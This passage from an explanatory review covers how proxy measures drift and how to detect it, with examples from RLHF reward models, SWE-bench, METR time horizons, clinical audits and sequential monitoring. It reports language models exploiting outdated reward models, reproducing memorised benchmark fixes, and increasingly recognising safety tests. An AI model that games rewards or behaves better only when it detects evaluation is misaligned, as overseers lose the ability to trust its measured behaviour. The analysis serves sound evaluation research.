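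The rule could therefore look reliable at first for a reason that training removes. At the start of another experiment covered by the review, the majority answer was right for only 37 per cent of questions. Even so, 92 per cent of rewards were correct, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority.

### Does refreshing the reward model help?

The obvious remedy is to collect new judgements as the language model changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, again with a large reward model in place of people. In each round, the latest language model wrote new answers, the large reward model compared them, and the researchers fitted a new reward model.

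Refreshing the reward model helped considerably. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the language model had moved far enough from the original, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at large distances. Fitting each new reward model to the judgements from all rounds, rather than only the latest, worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the reward model and the gold model remained after the fourth.

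When Wolf and colleagues started each round of training from the previous round's language model, they found that a language model that had learned to exploit an outdated reward model was hard to repair, even with a better reward model. Restarting from the original language model was more reliable, but it meant discarding the earlier training. Anyone who notices drift late may therefore have to replace the language model as well as the reward model.

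Human judges might produce weaker results. The simulated judges applied the same standard in every round, but people may tire, change their standards, or find it harder to compare answers as the answers improve. The language model was also small, with 410 million parameters.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to avoid collecting new judgements by reweighting the old ones, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current language model would be likely to write. An analyst can reweight old survey answers under covariate shift in the same way. In a summarising task, they fitted the reward model three times with this method. The gold model rated 73.6 per cent of the resulting summaries above the reference summaries, compared with 62.9 per cent under standard training. On a chatbot task, the gain was only about three percentage points.

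Most of the larger gain may have come from a change to the penalty rather than from the better reward model. At each refit, Ackermann and colleagues also made the penalty measure distance from the latest language model instead of the original. In a separate comparison, standard training achieved 59.6 per cent, the new penalty with the old reward model 67.5, and the full method 71.7. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without any change to the reward model, although this share is uncertain because each method was run only once.

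The reweighting was also very mild. Exact weights vary so much that a few pairs can dominate the result, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them. With their settings, if the current model was a million times less likely than the original model to write a pair of answers, that pair would count only about 1.4 per cent less than one that both models were equally likely to write. The two models' probabilities can differ by much more for longer answers, but the refitted reward models probably still relied heavily on judgements of answers that the language model had stopped writing.

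Baldo and colleagues found that retraining their reward model on the bad habits they had discovered didn't prevent new ones. Their own method worked better. Every five steps, a separate language model read a sample of answers and wrote penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to score highly. The counsellor scored 3.80 on the benchmark instead of 3.37, although its score from the reward model was slightly lower. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested their own method on a private set of conversations, and the penalties depend on the language model's ability to identify bad habits.

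Li and colleagues likewise revised their whole scoring system every five steps, and their method gave the best results of the five they compared. They argue that no fixed system can stay reliable in open-ended tasks. They tested only two tasks, which is too few to establish this, but their results do favour updating the scoring system.

Updating a reward from the model's own behaviour carries another risk. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an evaluator and a language model that adapt to each other without outside information can settle on the same shortcuts. *Checking the Checkers* reports mixed evidence. In one study, a fixed reward based on the model's confidence failed near step 100, while a version that updated with the model lasted the full 150 steps. In longer runs elsewhere, confidence-based rewards collapsed.

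A small amount of outside information may be enough to prevent this, though the amount needed evidently depends on the reward and on which cases people check. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), one model's answers to questions about an output determined the reward. Late in training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Including known correct answers for 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which correct answers for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

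### SWE-bench Verified

Developers generally use benchmarks to compare finished models rather than to train them. A benchmark can still go out of date, because its tasks may end up in training data and because defects in the tasks that hardly mattered for weak models can determine how strong ones rank.

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. According to OpenAI, each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests, some of which fail on the old code. Each project's programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that works equally well may fail them.

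OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove unfair tasks. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that many faults remained. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of the 138.

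In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For instance, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. Another 5.1 per cent had other faults.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems. That is about 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the full set. The true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The auditors also looked at problems that a model often failed, so they were likely to find tests that rejected correct solutions but unlikely to find tests that accepted wrong ones.

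The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before the audit. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible and all the others were sound, no model could score above 83.6 per cent without some knowledge of the hidden tests. The slowdown might then reflect the benchmark's limit rather than slower progress.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another AI model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

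This makes the score ambiguous. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks. If none of the 82 flawed tasks is among those 400, the model has solved 96 per cent of the sound ones. If 31 of the flawed tasks are, it has solved 88 per cent.

### Why defects matter more as models improve

Suppose 15 per cent of a benchmark's tasks reject correct answers, so a model can pass them only if it has memorised the answer the tests expect. If *s* is the share of sound tasks a model solves and *m* is the share of broken tasks it has memorised, then:

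score = 0.85 × s + 0.15 × m

| | Sound tasks solved | Broken tasks memorised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 40% | None | 34% |
| | 60% | None | 51% |
| | 40% | Half | 41.5% |
| Stronger models | 95% | None | 80.75% |
| | 99% | None | 84.15% |
| | 95% | Half | 88.25% |

Memorising half of the broken tasks adds 7.5 points to a model's score in both groups. This isn't enough to change which of the weaker models ranks first, but it lets a stronger model that solves 95 per cent of the sound tasks overtake one that solves 99 per cent.

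The memorised answers raise a model's score as much as solving another 8.8 per cent of the sound tasks would, so they can reverse a ranking only when the models' real abilities differ by less than that. Leading models often differ this little once they solve nearly everything, so the same defects distort the ranking more even if no model memorises more than before. Similarly, once all the hospital wards had become good, the remaining differences in their scores were mostly noise.

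A high score can also be a sign of the problem. In this example, a model can't score above 85 per cent without passing some broken tasks, so a score of 88.25 per cent is suspicious. But only someone who already knows how many tasks are broken would notice.

### The replacement had similar faults

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, about five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

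An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher then classed 200 of those as broken, while engineers working in groups of five classed 249 as broken. These counts are 27.4 and 34.1 per cent of all the tasks. Neither is a full count, because OpenAI describes no detailed review of the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

Unlike the broken tasks in the table, some of these were too easy, because their tests missed errors in incomplete solutions. The best model scored 80.3 per cent, which means it passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105.

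Weak tests can't account for all the faulty tasks that the best model passed. They were the main fault in about 30 tasks according to the first review and 69 according to the engineers. The model must have passed at least 26 or 36 tasks with other faults, such as overly strict tests or misleading descriptions. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original fix, or the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

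Models can also look up a task's answer during the test, even if they didn't see the task in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

The replacement failed partly because its makers built it the same way as the original, from changes programmers had made for their own purposes. OpenAI now asks for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust, but its examples of faulty tests are specific enough for outsiders to check.

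### When models outgrow the test

A benchmark can stop being informative even if every task is sound. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to 50 per cent. METR measures length by how long a human expert needs to complete the task, and makes the estimate by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures.

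When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. If a model succeeds at most of those 31, its success curve reaches 50 per cent at a task length beyond most of the data.

A simplified calculation shows how unstable the result then becomes. Suppose a model succeeds at 95 per cent of one-hour tasks and 80 per cent of eight-hour tasks. If the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles, the 50 per cent horizon is about 51 hours. If the model succeeds at 75 per cent of the eight-hour tasks, the horizon is about 28 hours, and at 85 per cent it is about 158 hours. With 31 long tasks, a difference of five percentage points is one or two tasks.

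Errors in the human completion times add further uncertainty. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting these errors could lower the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

The measure may still work well for weaker models, whose horizons lie in the middle of the range. For the strongest models, it shows that they can do most of the tasks, but it can't reliably measure how much harder a task they could do. Unlike the proxies that drifted without warning, this measure has a known limit, which METR publishes next to its results.

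### Tests that models recognise

Safety tests also depend on a model behaving in the test as it would in use. This is less certain if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run.

Recognising a test makes the result misleading only if the model behaves differently because of it. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 per cent of situations that it doesn't recognise as tests, and never breaks it when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2 per cent of tests, it will break the rule in 4.9 per cent of all tests. If it recognises 20.6 per cent, that figure falls to 4.0 per cent. A developer might record this as an improvement of nearly a fifth, although the model's behaviour in use hasn't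 changed.

A clean result also becomes weaker evidence as this model recognises more tests. If it faces 100 independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is 0.7 per cent when it recognises 2 per cent of tests and 1.7 per cent when it recognises 20.6 per cent. At either rate, a clean result would still be strong evidence against a problem of this size. But if it recognised 90 per cent of tests, its chance of passing them all would be 61 per cent. Recognition mainly weakens the evidence from good results, because a failed test would still reveal a real problem.

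The recognition rate is hard to measure. A model's written reasoning can show that it suspects a test, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. A model may also mistake real use for a test and behave better as a result. Its test results would then be closer to its behaviour in use than this calculation suggests.

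## How can drift be caught, and when should a measure be replaced?

METR can publish a limit for its time-horizon estimates because it knows how few long tasks its suite contains. Anyone who validates a proxy can similarly write down the conditions the proxy depends on and then monitor them.

### Watching the conditions

For the pulse, the list would include heart drugs. For official COVID-19 counts, it would include the share of tests that people take at home, and for a catch rate, the boats and their equipment. The British banking reform of 1971, the distribution of home tests and the change of fleets off Newfoundland after 1977 were all public events, so someone with such a list could have questioned each proxy as soon as the relevant event happened, without measuring the target.

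This check takes very little effort, but it misses any condition that nobody thought to list, and it doesn't measure how much harm a change does.

A record of conditions also helps people interpret an alarm. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes a music-streaming service that uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity can fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will leave, or because a database fault has replaced real activity with zeros, even though the subscribers haven't changed.

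The researchers simulated both cases and tried two methods of estimating the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) without new outcomes. One method assumes that the subscribers have changed, and the other assumes that only the way their data is recorded has changed.

| What happened | Error if you assume nothing changed | Error if you assume subscribers changed | Error if you assume recording changed |
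|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Making the wrong assumption was worse than ignoring the change, and neither method helped when both things happened. The faults were simulated in one dataset, but the results show why it is worth keeping a log of database faults.

### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a clinic uses a quick test to decide which patients are healthy. When the test was validated, 5 per cent of the patients it marked healthy were ill. To audit the test, the clinic takes a random sample of patients marked healthy and gives them a slower, more reliable examination, which serves as the anchor measure.

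The clinic wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing if the error rate doubles to 10 per cent, and at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The usual formula for the number of patients is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 150

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. At ten examinations a month, the audit takes 15 months. If the quick test passes 900 patients a month, the doubled error rate adds 45 missed illnesses a month, or 675 by the end of the audit.

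Among 150 patients, the clinic should expect seven or eight errors if nothing has changed and 15 if the rate has doubled. Errors come in whole numbers, so the clinic can't meet both of its targets exactly. An alarm set to go off at 13 errors has a 4 per cent chance of going off when the rate hasn't changed and a 75 per cent chance when it has doubled. At 12 errors, the chances are 7 and 83 per cent.

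The calculation also assumes that the clinic knows the original 5 per cent exactly. If the clinic estimated that figure from a sample as large as the new one, each sample needs about 340 patients. Large failures are much quicker to detect. By the same formula, detecting a rise to 20 per cent takes about 22 patients, or just over two months.

The sample has to be random because the cases that are easy to check may not be the ones that have changed. In the earlier customer survey, 2 per cent of the yeses from city customers and 56 per cent of those from rural customers had become wrong. A company that interviewed only city customers would conclude that the error rate had fallen from 5 to 2 per cent.

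The sample must also include cases the proxy passes. Clinics examine the patients a test flags because those patients may need treatment. These examinations reveal false alarms, but the number of missed illnesses could double without changing the results.

A random sample can give some cases a higher chance of selection than others. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that simple random sampling is inefficient when errors are rare, and proposes dividing cases into groups and sampling some cases more heavily.

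Suppose 100 of the 900 patients who pass have borderline results, and 27 of them are ill, compared with 18 of the other 800. If the clinic examines about 28 borderline patients and 76 others, and weights the results by group size, its estimate of how many are ill is as precise as one from 150 patients chosen with equal chances. If drift later moves the errors to patients with clear results, the estimate will still be right on average but less precise. The method only works if every patient has some chance of being selected and the clinic knows that chance.

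### Comparing proxies with different weaknesses

A second proxy can reveal drift without any anchor measure. Suppose one proxy is V + C + noise and another is V + D + noise, where D is a different condition. When you subtract one from the other, the target cancels out:

difference = C − D + noise

If C and D each have a variance of 0.25 and each noise term has a variance of 0.75, the difference has a variance of 2. If the variance of C rises to 4, the variance of the difference rises to 5.75. If the quantities are normally distributed and you know the original variance, about 12 readings give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a weakened correlation with the target can take dozens of readings.

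Comparing two proxies for the same target requires maintaining a second proxy. The comparison doesn't show which of the two has changed, though a third proxy with different weaknesses can help. The comparison also misses any condition that affects both proxies equally, because its effect cancels out along with the target's.

Machine-learning engineers use a related idea when they compare the predictions of several models. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor that uses disagreement between models to detect failures and is designed to ignore input changes that don't harm the predictions. Its guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rate varied more between runs than the researchers wanted.

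### Holdback groups

*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* calls the long-term holdback the best tool Google's researchers have found for validating proxies. The holdback is cumulative, so the comparison covers all the changes the company launched based on the same proxy.

Combining the launches makes small effects measurable. Suppose each of 20 launches raises daily use by 0.1 per cent, and detecting one such effect would take 40 million users. Together the launches raise use by about 2 per cent. An effect 20 times as large takes a four-hundredth as many users to detect, or 100,000.

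If the proxy implied a gain of 2 per cent and the holdback shows 0.5 per cent, the proxy may have drifted. But some shortfall is normal even with a valid proxy, because the company chose launches with high readings and some of those readings were high by chance. The shortfall is therefore best compared with those in earlier holdbacks. The check takes a long time and doesn't identify which launches fell short, and users in the holdback go without any real improvements.

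Holdbacks can also reveal outcomes that would otherwise go unobserved because of the decisions made. The lender described earlier rejected 400 applicants and never learned that the share who would have defaulted had fallen from 40 to 10 per cent. If it had approved 40 of them at random, it would have seen about 16 defaults before the change and about four after. The price of this information is the money lost on those defaults.

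Similarly, the bank whose high interest rates caused half of its defaults saw no error in its predictions. If it had charged a random group the ordinary rate, 4 per cent of that group would have defaulted instead of 8 per cent. Doctors can't always run this kind of test, since it may mean withholding a treatment they believe works.

### Re-fitting on a schedule

Google also re-fits its proxies every five to six months. Its researchers built one proxy from over 300 experiments and tested it on more than 500 related experiments over the following six months. When an experiment had a significant long-term effect on the number of daily users, the proxy detected it 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for the short-term number of daily users. The proxy was never significant in the wrong direction, although the researchers had seen this in other analyses, in fewer than 1 per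 cent of experiments.

This is good evidence that the proxy lasted for six months, but it doesn't show that six months is the right interval, because the researchers didn't report how an older proxy would have done. "Long-term" also meant the last week of a 30-day experiment, so the proxy could pass this test and still miss effects that take a year to appear. This is another reason to keep a holdback.

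Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, developed another way to build a proxy from a company's old experiments. They define a proxy's quality as:

quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here *r* is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term metric. The noise is the error variance in measuring the proxy, and the signal is how much the true effects on the proxy vary between experiments.

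The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose proxy A has an *r* of 0.9 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8, while proxy B has an *r* of 0.6 and a ratio of 0.5. A's quality is 0.30 and B's is 0.49, so B is better. With 100 times as many users, the noise falls to a hundredth, the qualities become 0.87 and 0.60, and A is better. A company that started running smaller experiments might need to change its proxy even though neither metric had drifted.

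The method assumes that old and new experiments draw their true effects from the same distribution. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption and warn that the method may not work well where conditions change a lot, though they found no significant evidence against the assumption in their data. On 307 experiments, their proxy had an average quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method. They divided the experiments into four groups and tested the method on each group after fitting it to the other three. Some tests therefore used experiments older than those the method was fitted to, so the result can't show how the proxy's quality changes over time.

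Re-fitting corrects a changed slope or offset, and comparing successive fits can reveal drift. But each re-fit needs fresh readings from the anchor. If a proxy's offset grows by one point a month, re-fitting every six months allows an error of up to six points. If the outcomes used for re-fitting arrive 24 months late, the error reaches 30 points just before each re-fit. Re-fitting can also hide harm, as it did when the bank adjusted its model to match the defaults it was causing.

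### Checking outcomes as they arrive

An organisation that tests its audit results every month will eventually raise a false alarm. With 12 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 per cent. Sequential methods let people check after every case without this problem.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that works like a series of bets. Once the outcome of a new case is known, the method calculates the prediction's error and the share of comparison cases with larger errors. If nothing has changed, this share, *p*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If predictions have become worse, *p* tends to be small.

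In a simplified version of the method, a gambler starts with £1 and bets that *p* will be small, so each case multiplies the money by 1.5 − *p*. If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance of reaching £100 is at most 1 per cent, however long the game lasts. But if drift makes *p* about 0.1 each time, each case multiplies the money by 1.4, and the gambler passes £100 after 14 cases. The real method spreads its bets over several strategies.

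The basic version of this method also raises alarms about harmless changes. WATCH therefore runs a second monitor of the inputs alone. When that monitor detects a shift, WATCH starts giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, and raises an alarm only if this doesn't account for the errors. In a test with data from a survey of medical spending, the population changed in a way that didn't harm the predictions, and only the basic method raised an alarm.

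When the link between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 outcomes to detect the change, depending on the dataset. A rival method with the same limit on false alarms needed 537 to 803. The advantage was smaller when Prinster and colleagues used a looser standard, which limits only how often false alarms occur on average. WATCH's delays were then 102 outcomes against 111 on one dataset and 143 against 193 on another, with no real difference on the third (156 against 154).

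WATCH needs outcomes, so it can't shorten the wait for them. At ten audited cases a month, 116 outcomes would take almost a year. WATCH's guarantee also assumes that its weights are right, so an alarm may mean only that the weights are wrong. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, Prinster and colleagues infer that the link has changed. If both monitors do, they attribute the alarms to an extreme shift in the inputs, but such a shift could hide a simultaneous change in the link. They also corrected the theory because earlier versions of the paper left out a necessary assumption, though they say the experiments are unaffected.

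### Finding where a model fails

An audit can also show which cases a model no longer handles reliably. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use a small set of recent labelled cases to train a second model that predicts when the old model will be wrong. They use its predictions to adjust lists of plausible answers, such as possible diagnoses, making them longer where the old model is unreliable.

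As with the customer survey, a good average can hide failures in one group. In tests on simulated data and on images of tissue from two hospitals, standard lists contained the right answer in 90 per cent of all cases, but much less often in the difficult ones. The audited lists contained it more often in difficult cases and were not much longer overall.

One version of the method comes with a guarantee for the unreliable cases, but that guarantee depends on how well the second model identifies them. Suppose a fifth of all cases are truly unreliable, and the second model puts 4 per cent of all cases in the wrong group. The guaranteed coverage for the unreliable cases then falls from 90 per cent to:

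0.90 − 1.1 × 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.68

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good second model is hard to train with very little data. Their smallest experiments used 200 labelled cases, which would take 20 months to collect at ten a month. They also leave drift that continues during monitoring to future work.

### Indicators for late outcomes

While outcomes are missing, organisations often rely on indirect signs. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, sorts these into seven types:

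| Indicator | Main blind spot |
|---|---|
| Changes in the model's scores | The meaning of a score can change while the scores look the same |
| Changes in the inputs | Same problem, and many input changes are harmless |
| The model's uncertainty | A model can be confident and wrong |
| Disagreement between models | Models with similar training can fail together |
| Complaints, manual reviews and overruled decisions | They arrive late, and staffing or policy also affects them |
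| The earliest outcomes | Cases that resolve quickly may not be typical |
| Substitute outcomes, such as alerts from card networks | They become less accurate unless someone checks them against real outcomes |

Solozobov expects the last four to be better at detecting a change in the link between inputs and outcomes, but the experiment tested only the first three, on about 590,000 online payments over six months. The combined indicators detected the change in all ten tests in which Solozobov added noise to the inputs, with or without changing the outcomes too. They detected it in none of the five tests in which Solozobov changed only the outcomes, by gradually relabelling fraud as legitimate until the recorded fraud rate was 0.2 per cent. That failure was inevitable, as it was in the Lending Club experiment.

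The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the changes to the inputs were enormous, with readings more than 50 times the usual alarm threshold. Solozobov also counted a change as detected if the combined score differed from its value for the same month without the added noise, but a real company has no unaltered copy of the month to compare with. The combined score falls over time even without drift, because part of it measures how old the latest outcomes are, so a company might not know why it had fallen.

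Solozobov suggests checking real outcomes at least every 30 days. That interval depends on an assumed rate at which evidence goes out of date, and Solozobov presents it as a hypothesis to test in other settings. But the experiment supports the more general advice that these indicators should supplement audits, not replace them.

### When the anchor drifts

An anchor measure can go out of date too. Suppose the clinic's examiners found every illness at validation but now miss half of them, perhaps because they have less time for each patient. If the quick test's true error rate has risen from 5 to 10 per cent, the audit will still show 5 per cent.

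Drift in the anchor can also cause a false alarm. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* distinguishes the true outcome from the recorded one. If the clinic starts to count milder cases as illness, the recorded error rate may rise even though neither the test nor the patients have changed.

One check is to have examiners reassess old cases without telling them which ones are old. If the clinic kept scans from 50 patients whom examiners judged ill at validation, and examiners now find illness in only 25 of them, the anchor has changed. This check works only if the original material survives, and it can't show how well examiners handle new kinds of cases.

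Despite this objection, audits can still work with an imperfect anchor, as long as it doesn't drift in the same direction as the proxy at the same time. A slow medical examination and a quick chemical test have few weaknesses in common, so a change in one will usually make their results diverge. The divergence is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't show which measure has changed, as the dispute over tree rings and their reference temperatures illustrates.

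### Repair or replace

The right response depends on what has changed. In the model M = V + C + noise, if the average of C rises by 4, readings will be 4 too high on average, and subtracting 4 from each one repairs the proxy. If the slope of the relationship between M and V changes, estimating V from M requires a new formula.

A weaker correlation is harder to fix. Re-fitting gives better estimates than the old formula, but it can't undo the model's drop in correlation from 0.89 to 0.68 when C varies more. If someone can measure C, they can subtract it from M. Noise is then the only source of error, and the correlation rises to 0.92, above the original 0.89.

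Replacing a proxy makes most sense when, even after re-fitting, it is too weak for the decisions that depend on it and nobody can measure the condition that weakened it. The new measure needs its own validation because it may share the old one's faults, as SWE-bench Pro did.

### Rules fixed in advance

People often have a stake in whether a measure is kept, so it is easier to agree on an audit's sample, its alarm threshold and the response to an alarm before anyone knows the result.

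The threshold should reflect how much decline is acceptable. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends treating monitoring as a formal statistical test with a tolerance that the user sets. This avoids alarms about trivial changes but makes moderate ones harder to detect. If the clinic tolerates an error rate of up to 8 per cent, it needs about 1,220 examinations to show that a true rate of 10 per cent exceeds the limit, which would take about ten years at ten a month. It needs about 115 if the true rate is 15 per cent.

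The rules also need to allow for false alarms. Suppose an organisation audits 100 measures, ten of which have drifted. The audit has an 80 per cent chance of flagging a measure that has drifted and a 5 per cent chance of flagging one that hasn't. On average, it will flag eight drifted measures and 4.5 good ones. If only two measures have drifted, it will flag an average of 1.6 drifted measures and 4.9 good ones, so replacing every flagged measure would discard more good measures than bad.

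Suppose undetected drift costs £300,000 and a replacement that would prevent this loss costs £100,000. In the first case, 64 per cent of alarms are correct, so replacing the measure after an alarm saves £192,000 on average, more than the replacement costs. In the second, only 25 per cent are correct and replacement saves about £74,000, so a second audit is the better response. Repeating the audit on the measures that raised alarms would cut false alarms from 4.9 to about 0.25, but it would also miss a fifth of the drifted measures among them and delay replacing the rest.

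### Running the old and new measures together

A new measure breaks the series of past readings. In the earlier example, a city's index of street cleanliness read 70, 72 and 74, and a new index read 68 in the fourth year. If the city had also kept the old index that year and it had read 76, the city would know that the new index reads 8 points lower and that the streets hadn't become dirtier. It could then add 8 to the new readings to continue the series.

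A single year of overlap gives only a rough estimate of the gap. If the gap varies by about 3 points from one reading to the next, nine paired readings reduce the error in its average to about 1 point. The city also needs readings from both clean and dirty streets, because the gap may differ between them.

Joining the two series doesn't correct drift in the old one. Suppose the old index was accurate in the first year but had drifted 4 points too high by the fourth. Matching the new index to it would make every later year look 4 points cleaner compared with the first year. To correct this, the city needs anchor readings from both the start and the end of the old series, which is a good reason to keep the original photographs or inspection notes.

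Running both measures costs more, and it can make the new one look better than it is. While bonuses still depend on the old index, nobody has a reason to game the new one or to favour the streets it covers. Its link to real cleanliness may weaken once bonuses depend on it, so the city should validate it again after the switch.
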